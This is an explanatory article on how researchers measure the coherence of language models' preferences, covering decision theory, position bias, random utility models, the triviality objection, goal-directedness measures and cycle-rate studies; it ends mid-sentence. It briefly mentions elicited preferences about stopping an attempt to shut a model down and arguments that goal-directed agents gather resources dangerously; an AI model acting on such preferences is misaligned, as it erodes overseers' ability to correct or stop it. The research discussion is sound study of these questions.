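# Measuring the coherence of AI systems and comparing it across levels of capability

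## What does it mean for an AI system to be coherent?

In AI research, coherence broadly means that a system's choices or actions fit together. A system falls short of this if it reverses its ranking of two outcomes when they are listed in a different order, or if it starts one task and drifts into another. Most recent measurements concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that now also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, argues that coherent values are probably a precondition for trusting an autonomous agent in situations unlike those in its training.

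Researchers disagree about whether coherence grows with capability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the preferences of language models become more coherent as the models get larger. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that on the hardest questions the errors of larger models tended to be less coherent, though the trend was noisy. Whether these findings contradict each other depends on what each group measured. Much of the vocabulary for describing what they measured comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

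### Preferences and utility functions

A preference ranks one option against another rather than grading either alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose a chooser prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam.

Decision theorists usually start from a weaker relation, "at least as good as", and use it to define strict preference and indifference. The chooser strictly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok but Bangkok is not at least as good as Cardiff. If each is at least as good as the other, the chooser is indifferent. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

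A chooser may also have neither a preference between two options nor indifference, which decision theorists call a preferential gap. From outside, a gap looks much like indifference, because the chooser favors neither option. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes the two by slightly improving, or "sweetening", one option. Someone who is indifferent between Bangkok and Cardiff will prefer Cardiff if a free breakfast is added there, but someone with a gap may still have no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that it could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

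Transitivity requires that someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. If they prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff instead, their preferences form a cycle. A cycle doesn't have to come from carelessness. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a buyer comparing three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because of its red ornament, box 2 to box 3 because of its green one, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue one. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but the three together don't give a consistent ranking of the boxes.

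A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, one exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. A cycle rules it out because Cardiff's number would have to exceed Bangkok's, Bangkok's exceed Amsterdam's, and Amsterdam's exceed Cardiff's. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 500 represent the holiday ranking as well as 1, 2 and 3 do.

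### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

To learn how far apart the options lie, one needs choices that involve risk. Offer the chooser either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the chooser is indifferent. Suppose that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Bangkok then has utility 3/4, because the lottery is worth ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. This weighted average is the lottery's expected utility. In general,

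EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of lottery L, p(o) is the probability of each and u(o) its utility. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and changes nothing of substance.

The calculation assumed that the chooser values lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what preferences must be like for that assumption to hold. Their theorem has four axioms, which apply to preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if the chooser ranks Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok. The fourth, independence, requires that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok,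 then a lottery over Cardiff and any third prospect is at least as good as the same lottery with Bangkok in place of Cardiff. The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This is a conditional statement. It represents preferences that satisfy the axioms, and does not say that any person, company or machine has such preferences. People often do not. The economist Maurice Allais made the point in the 1950s, and the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives a version with 100 numbered tickets:

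| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer the sure $2,400 of L2 to L1, but also prefer L3 to L4. No utility function allows both. After we cancel the last column, which is identical within each pair, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500), while preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

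The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the chooser. Someone who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, but the *Decision Theory* article on Encyclopedia.com points out that they need not compute it or even have the concept. The theorem doesn't restrict what the chooser cares about either. The holiday ranking above happens to be alphabetical, and a traveler who cared only about spelling would still satisfy the axioms.

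### How researchers elicit preferences from a language model

The usual method is forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the options shown. Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, labeled A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only one letter. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. These are stated preferences, because the model's answer doesn't bring about either outcome.

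If "preference" just means whatever the chooser picks, a forced-choice experiment cannot test completeness, which holds automatically because the chooser must pick something. Most philosophers instead treat preference as a judgment that explains choices. On that view, a chooser that answers "A" may be indifferent between the options or may not rank them at all.

One answer is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a character), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can therefore ask the question many times and count the answers. If the model picks Cardiff over Bangkok in 16 of 20 samples, the estimated choice probability for Cardiff is 0.8.

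If a model's developer exposes its token probabilities, a single query gives the probability of each choice, which repeated sampling can only estimate. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, labeled their options 1 and 2 and read off the probability of each digit as the first token of the reply. The two digits together accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so ignoring other replies lost little. However, the first token comes before any written reasoning, and models that reason first may choose differently. The method also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, for which these probabilities are not available.

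Both methods are subject to position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it is listed. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders. Suppose a model picks Cardiff over Bangkok 90% of the time when Cardiff comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average, 75%, estimates its preference, and the 30-point difference measures the position bias.

The order of the options can have a very large effect on which one a model chooses. In the text comparisons that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed, older models chose the first item anywhere from 11% of the time (GPT-3.5 judging film summaries) to 92% (Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions). Newer models still show the effect. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models, with reasoning turned off, which of two qualities a future update should improve, and presented all 496 pairs in both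 orders. Swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and in 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Position seems to matter most when the options have nearly equal utility, which is where *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found its effect concentrated.

Averaging over the two orders removes the bias from the estimate but also loses information. A model that always takes the first option picks Cardiff 100% of the time in one order and never in the other, which averages to 50%. An indifferent model with no position bias also averages 50%, so the two can be distinguished only by looking at the figures for each order separately.

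Averaging can make choices look more orderly than they were. Wasson and colleagues had five models compare violations of seven moral principles at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order in which the violations were presented changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one. Yet when the researchers averaged over both orders and all severity levels, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from a single order and severity level.

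The effect of position is also hard to separate from the effect of labels, because the option listed first is usually labeled "A" and a model may favor that letter. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, researchers do not dispute that these biases are large, but they still disagree about their direction. A careful protocol varies both position and labels. The protocol in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows each pair in both orders equally often, draws the label letters at random, and rewords the instructions in four ways.

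### From choice probabilities to utilities

An ordinary utility function cannot represent an AI model that picks Cardiff over Bangkok 80% of the time. Random utility models can, because they give each option's value a random part. The probability of choosing x over y is then the probability that x's value is higher on that occasion.

The version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In a Thurstonian model the utility of each option follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², independently of the others. The probability of choosing x over y is then

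P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: it gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take means of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and a variance of 0.5 for each. The square root is then 1, and the formula predicts that Cardiff beats Bangkok 60% of the time, Bangkok beats Amsterdam 77% of the time, and Cardiff beats Amsterdam 84% of the time. Lower the variances to 0.02 and Cardiff beats Bangkok 89% of the time, with the same means. Fitting works in the other direction: a computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones. The remaining mismatch measures how badly a single noisy ranking describes the choices.

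The Thurstonian model gives x a probability above one half of being chosen over y exactly when x has the higher mean, so it cannot fit majority choices that form a cycle, whatever numbers are used. A looser test, the general random utility model, does not assume bell curves or independence and requires only that the choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. For example, an AI system might use one of three rankings on each occasion, with equal chance: Cardiff–Bangkok–Amsterdam, Bangkok–Amsterdam–Cardiff, or Amsterdam–Cardiff–Bangkok. Cardiff then beats Bangkok, Bangkok beats Amsterdam, and Amsterdam beats Cardiff, each two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle even though every choice came from a transitive ranking. The general model can fit this pattern, but the Thurstonian model cannot. If each of the three majorities rose to 80%, the general model could not fit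 them either, because it requires P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) to be at most 1 for any three options.

### Three things called coherence

Everything so far concerns whether a system's choices between different pairs of options fit one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used "coherence" to mean this kind of consistency.

Hägele and colleagues measured the consistency of outcomes between runs by giving a model the same task many times and looking at how much the results varied. Their measure doesn't involve ranking options, and it applies to errors, so it needs a correct answer to compare against. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a broken model giving the same answer to every input would count as extremely coherent, and so would a rock. The objection is right about the definition, and repeatable behavior is not by itself evidence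 that a system is pursuing anything.

Keeping a goal over time is a separate kind of coherence. An agent told to find the cheapest trip to Cardiff may still be looking for it two hundred steps later, or it may have started reorganizing a spreadsheet instead. Short questions comparing pairs of cities will not show which of these happens. The overview *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that larger models have more consistent preferences, and that current models' personas drift over long dialogues and working sessions.

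So the claims of 2025 and 2026 can both be true. A model may rank holidays, or anything else, in a consistent order and still give scattered wrong answers to a hard physics problem, because a stable ranking doesn't help it solve the problem. But separating the meanings of coherence does not settle every disagreement. *Incoherent Values?* also tested consistency among choices, using ladders of statements in which each step up should win more comparisons than the one below. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

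## If every behavior maximizes some utility function, can coherence be tested?

Scoring a system's coherence assumes that its behavior could fail to fit any utility function. A familiar objection is that every behavior maximizes some utility function, so calling a system coherent is uninformative.

### How to make any behavior optimal

Suppose a robot twitches left or right three times, with a random number generator deciding each twitch. Eight histories are possible. If the robot twitches left, right, right, we can then assign that history utility 1 and the other seven utility 0. The robot has reached the highest utility available, so it counts as a utility maximizer. We could have done the same for any of the other seven histories.

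The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a version that covers everything an agent would do as well as what it did. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it collects less. The same problem arises in economics. Zambrano (2005) showed that any sequence of actions could have come from an agent maximizing utility over time, if an analyst sees only the actions and knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs.

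Shah was criticizing the argument that people won't notice failures of coherence in an agent much smarter than they are, because the agent would have noticed them first, so they should model it as an expected-utility maximizer, and that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the mathematics behind this argument. Shah instead objects that the dangers people have identified come from goal-directed behavior, such as gathering resources to bring about some outcome, and the twitching robot maximizes expected utility without behaving this way. So an agent's intelligence doesn't by itself show that it is goal-directed. Shah left open whether people will build goal-directed agents anyway.

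None of this refutes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only one history of a world without chance never sees the agent choose between lotteries. The main remaining axiom is transitivity, which the observer can always satisfy by ranking the history the agent chose above the others.

### One agent, two descriptions

Suppose an agent holds a ticket to Amsterdam. It pays $1 to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, another $1 to swap that for Cardiff, and another $1 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. It now has its original ticket and $3 less, which makes it the victim of a money pump.

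If we treat the tickets as the outcomes, the three swaps form a cycle and no utility function fits them. The fees rule out indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the tickets might have swapped for free but would not have paid.

If the outcomes are the routes by which the agent came to hold a ticket, a utility function is easy to find:

| Route | Ticket at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|
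| Keeps Amsterdam | Amsterdam | 0 |
| Amsterdam → Bangkok | Bangkok | 1 |
| Amsterdam → Bangkok → Cardiff | Cardiff | 2 |
| Amsterdam → Bangkok → Cardiff → Amsterdam | Amsterdam | 3 |

Every swap now raises the agent's utility, even though its behavior hasn't changed. The first and last rows, which end with the same ticket, can now have different utilities.

It is sometimes reasonable to count the route an agent took as part of the outcome. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveler, who wanted to spend some time in Paris. But if every difference between outcomes can count, no behavior can fail the test. When the agent gets the Amsterdam ticket back, it is slightly older and has made three trades, so its situation, described in full detail,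 is new. Without a repeated option, its choices cannot form a cycle.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the construction is valid but doesn't help anyone predict the robot. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts a robot that only twitches. A program that models the whole world, and then picks whichever action leads to the history with utility 1, is much longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, however, asking what would win is usually a better way to predict the next move than working through the code by hand. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict it.

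This correctly separates the robot from the chess program, but "best" depends on who is predicting. Many people understand their laptops best by imagining that the machine wants something, but that doesn't make a laptop goal-directed. Comparing program lengths makes the answer depend less on the observer, because switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. However, there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

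Grace argues that coherence can matter without excluding any behavior, because it can still make some behaviors more likely than others. An agent's internal preferences may also conflict, even if an outsider could justify its behavior. Grace imagines an assistant bot that offers $5 a week for its user's gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then switches to a $6 membership that allows only evening visits. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. A utility function that rewards agreeing to offers would fit this behavior. But if the bot really wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

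Grace expects that when a bot changes, the new version will look much like the old one but waste less. An agent that would accept any price between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one elaborate sequence of trades. Settling on a price would also tend to make the agent more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself gets more done. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and points out that people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's lotteries.

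*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), also by Grace, lists conditions under which an agent would change in response to its own inconsistency. It has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for the problem to be worth fixing, respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A language model answering one-letter questions hardly meets any of these conditions. It loses nothing by giving a bad answer, and answering does not change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Pressure toward coherence would have to come from training, or from developers keeping some models and dropping others. So for language models, Grace's argument amounts to a prediction about what training does, and nobody can test it without a measure of coherence that some behavior would fail.

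Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximizer. Grace relies on internal preferences, but a footnote to the essay identifies them by their tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Ngo argued that this again defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's construction still applies.

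Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and they resemble something real, since people who take enough damage die. But a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that health points would still be a great advance if doctors could use them for triage. Ngo agreed that they would be useful if they worked for that purpose.

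A ranking can summarize a model's choices, and predict more of them, without any account of what happens inside the model. Ngo's objection is much stronger against inferring from a high coherence score that the model has goals in the sense that worries people. Shah and Grace turned out to disagree only slightly about that inference. In the same exchange, they agreed that an agent with weak goals has some reason to pursue them more consistently, but Shah still doubted whether intelligence alone gives an agent even weak goals.

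### What makes coherence testable

The table of routes worked because we chose the outcomes after seeing the behavior. If the observer has to choose them beforehand, some behavior fails the test.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* proves this for a world without chance, in which an agent moves between states and only the final state has value. Suppose the states are our three cities, and the agent can travel between any two of them at each step but always stays where it is. When it starts in Amsterdam, it could go to Cardiff but doesn't, so Amsterdam must be worth at least as much as Cardiff. When it starts in Cardiff, the same reasoning shows that Cardiff must be worth at least as much as Amsterdam. This applies to Bangkok too, so the agent's behavior fits only a utility function that values all three cities equally. The theorem excludes that function as trivial because every policy maximizes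 it. In general, a policy fits only the trivial function when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

The restriction to final states is essential because any policy would be optimal again if the utility function could also reward what happens along the way. The proof also requires knowing what the agent would do from every starting city, which can't be learned from a single journey. It fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

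Language models are unusually easy to test in this respect because a researcher can put each question to a model in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier ones. When a person reverses a choice, the previous choice may have influenced them, but that cannot explain a model's reversal across separate conversations.

Someone still has to decide which differences make two outcomes distinct. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. The cycle disappears if we split staying home into two outcomes, one in which Maurice has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down mountaineering. He then ranks staying home instead of Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying home instead of mountaineering last, perhaps because he finds it cowardly.

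Broome pointed out that redescribing outcomes in this way can make the requirements of rationality vacuous, as Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Broome's remedy in *Weighing Goods* (1991) was to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* argues instead that standard decision theory assumes the description captures everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot be used to judge whether the description is good. On either view, the axioms don't determine which outcomes a researcher should use.

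With language models, it is often easy to decide which outcomes to count as different. A model that picks whichever of Cardiff and Bangkok is listed first would be consistent if "Cardiff, listed first" and "Cardiff, listed second" were different outcomes, but hardly anyone would accept that, since the trip is the same. A model that prefers a medicine when the question mentions a doctor is harder to judge, because the doctor might be evidence that the medicine works.

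We can also require one utility function to predict new choices. The function that gives 1 to left, right, right doesn't predict the robot's fourth twitch. A ranking of tickets is more useful, because once an agent has chosen Bangkok over Amsterdam and Cardiff over Bangkok, the ranking predicts that it will choose Cardiff over Amsterdam, and its actual choice could show that prediction to be wrong. The number of predictions grows quickly with the number of options. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which can be ranked with 500 numbers, and those numbers predict a choice for each of 124,750 pairs.

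Penalizing complicated utility functions has a similar effect. A utility function that singles out one history of 100 random left-or-right twitches takes 100 binary digits to specify, as many as a list of the twitches. By contrast, "Prefers the cheapest trip" takes four words and might account for thousands of bookings. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgment, but the robot would fail under almost any penalty.

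### A measure of how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper quantifies this predictive success with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

Their main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it maximizes a utility function that equals +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

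To test the hypothesis one first has to say what it predicts. "The mouse always gets the cheese" would be too strict, because a clumsy mouse can want cheese. For each level of success that a mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behavior that achieves it. With a single decision d, this behavior has the form

P(d) = exp(β · u(d)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′)),

where the sum runs over the available moves d′ and u is the expected utility of each. The number β describes how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches a mouse that never misses. A value of β = ln 2, about 0.69, predicts that the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which is the best fit.

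The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin flip:

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behavior equally well. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because halving β compensates for it. If the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of utility functions and reports the highest score.

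The experiments used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the agent act randomly between 10% and 90% of the time. Its score fell toward zero as its actions became more random, both for the true goal and for the best goal the search could find. In the other, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and used an agent that always acted optimally. Its score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best goal the search found stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal consisting of just those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal it had been optimizing.

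MEG avoids the triviality objection only if the user leaves the agent's own actions out of the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the agent may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. And the score can change with the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in one early move leads them into different situations.

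*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of its examples only weakly support this conclusion. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as optimal movement. If every move has the same utility, the formula predicts random movement at every value of β, and the mouse scores zero. That seems right, since its movements are no evidence that it wants to reach the black hole.

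Their point about how precisely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. The formula can compare these hypotheses only if the experiment includes cases where they predict different moves, such as a grid with a second kind of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method models one agent in a world that doesn't respond to its reasoning. Two mice that each try to guess the other's move require a different model, in which the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

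But a score that depends on the choice of outcomes can still be objective. Two laboratories that use the same mouse, grid and set of utility functions should get the same MEG. They should also agree that the agent with the three tickets has cyclic preferences over tickets and consistent preferences over routes.

A coherence score is therefore relative to a stated set of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats outcomes as a partition of the possibilities, so every possibility belongs to exactly one outcome. Researchers choose a partition when they decide what counts as the same option. Yazan, for example, counted reversals by treating each quality as the same option in either position. If position were part of the outcome, those reversals would be consistent, and Claude Sonnet 5's reversal rate would fall from 46.2% to zero.

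## How often do a model's choices form cycles?

Once researchers have defined the options, they can count how often a model's choices are inconsistent with any ranking of them. The usual measure is the cycle rate, the share of sampled triples in which the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Checking triples is enough if the model picks a winner in every pair, because any set of choices that contains a longer cycle then also contains a cycle of three.

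### What a cycle rate measures

A triple contains three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices, and two of them are cycles. A model that chooses at random from each pair will therefore produce a cycle in one triple out of four, on average.

Now suppose that the model has a true order, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, and that each choice follows this order with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the model gets only the Cardiff–Amsterdam pair wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p), or if it gets only that pair right, which has probability p(1 − p)². Adding the two gives

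cycle rate = p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is the coin-flipper's 25%. At p = 0.9 it is 9%, and at p = 0.99 about 1%.

The cycle rate can fall from 9% in a weaker model to 1% in a stronger one even if both have the same underlying ranking, because the weaker model may follow it less reliably. A low rate is still informative, because decisiveness alone doesn't produce one. If a single coin toss fixed a model's answer to each pair, the model would be perfectly decisive, always giving the same answer to the same pair, but about a quarter of its triples would still form cycles.

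Real choices are more reliable when the options differ more in value, because they are easier to tell apart. If the model follows its order 90% of the time for neighboring cities and 99% of the time for Cardiff against Amsterdam, the cycle rate is only 1.8%. The rate also depends on how many answers each choice is based on. A model that follows its order in 70% of single answers has a cycle rate of 21%. If a researcher instead asks about each pair 20 times and takes the majority answer, the majority follows the order about 97% of the time and the cycle rate drops to 3%.

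This makes it risky to compare cycle rates from different experiments. When language models judged long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), two newer models, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5, had higher cycle rates (12.2% and 15.3%) than GPT-4o (4.7%). These rates may be higher than those in other studies simply because good answers to the same question are hard to rank.

### Utility Engineering

The best-known evidence that cycles become rarer with capability comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. They asked the forced-choice question about each pair of states of the world 20 times, ten in each order. To limit the number of questions, they used about 9,000 of the possible pairs of their 500 outcomes by default. They began with a random selection, fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, and then added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted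 utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

They then sampled triples at random and computed the probability of a cycle. As their measure of capability they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The first version of the paper gave these correlations across models:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Probability of a cycle (logarithmic scale) | −0.79 |
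| Error of the fitted Thurstonian model | −0.77 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with stated odds | −0.91 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with unstated odds | −0.77 |
| Share of free answers that name the highest-utility option | 0.87 |

Every correlation suggests that more capable models are more coherent. Later versions revised the two lottery figures to −0.87 and −0.68, which doesn't change the conclusion.

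The probability of a cycle dropped below 1% for the largest models. For GPT-4o it was about 2.5%, based on the logarithm of −1.61 given in the conference version. For a simulated model that answers at random, it was 33%. Coin flips should give 25%, so the calculation must differ in some detail from the simple count above, and it is safest to compare its results only with each other.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one ranking could predict new choices by fitting utilities to some pairs of outcomes and predicting the winner in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for the random answerer. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices over these outcomes largely follow one order, and that the method doesn't find an order in random answers.

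The cycle rate is weaker evidence about the trend. The paper also measured average confidence, the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome, and took its rise with capability (a correlation of 0.80) as a sign of completeness. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. The random answerer averaged 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. Noise in a model's answers lowers its confidence, raises its cycle rate and makes its choices harder to predict. If larger models simply answer more reliably, all three measures will improve together, so they shouldn't count as three separate findings.

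The lottery experiments tested a different property, whether the utility of a lottery matches the expected utility of its outcomes. If the fitted utilities are 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, a fifty-fifty lottery between the two should have a utility of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues fitted each lottery's utility from the model's choices between it and other outcomes, and measured how far it was from the expected value. In some questions the model had to work out the odds for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

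This test requires more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do. The theorem derives the distances between utilities from choices among lotteries, while a Thurstonian model derives them from how reliably the chooser favors one outcome over another. A chooser could satisfy all four axioms and still fail the test because the two scales differed. Larger models come closer to passing, and this is therefore more surprising than their low cycle rates, although less noisy answers would shrink this error too.

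The last row of the table covers questions that the model answered in its own words, such as which one painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. So for the largest models, a ranking built from one-letter answers also predicts most answers to a different kind of question, though it misses a large minority. These are still stated preferences, since the choices are hypothetical.

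Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model, but on the largest they did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to its choices. The largest model evidently contains the information, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it to choose.

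### Choices that the model has to act on

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test with choices that had consequences. They gave 20 models from ten providers two tasks at a time and told them to name one on the first line and then start on it. The choice determined what the model had to do next, though it is unclear whether doing a dull task is bad for a model.

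One experiment used questions in the style of the website Quora as tasks. There were ten categories with 20 questions each, and the researchers paired each question only with the questions of the same number in the other nine categories, which gives 900 pairs and 2,400 triples. Another experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional work. For these tasks, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models beforehand.

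The models had strong preferences, many of them shared. Nearly all favored "leisure" questions, which a language model had generated by working backward from essays the models wrote when they could choose any topic. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The rankings of the ten categories had a correlation of 0.79 for a typical pair of models. Random answers would not agree across models like this, so the order in these choices can't all be due to chance.

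Many of the 20 models score near the top of MMLU, so Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks on which the models scored from 12 to 57. On the Quora questions, the correlation between this index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Correlations with six other measures, including release date, ranged from −0.64 to −0.82. On the GDPval tasks, the correlations with the same six measures were weaker, from −0.41 to −0.63.

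More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on GDPval. Strength here means how far the fitted choice probabilities lie from 50% after removing position bias. Under the formula p(1 − p), stronger preferences lead to fewer cycles, so they alone would produce part of the fall in the cycle rate. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the rate fell by more than this effect would produce.

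Position bias also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers showed the two tasks in a random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. A model that always picks the first task therefore chooses between tasks at random and has a cycle rate of 25%, even if it would rank the tasks with perfect consistency without the bias. Some of the biases were very large. For example, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first of two equally attractive GDPval tasks by odds of about 257 to 1.

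Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose position bias would give one position at least 76% of the choices between equally attractive tasks:

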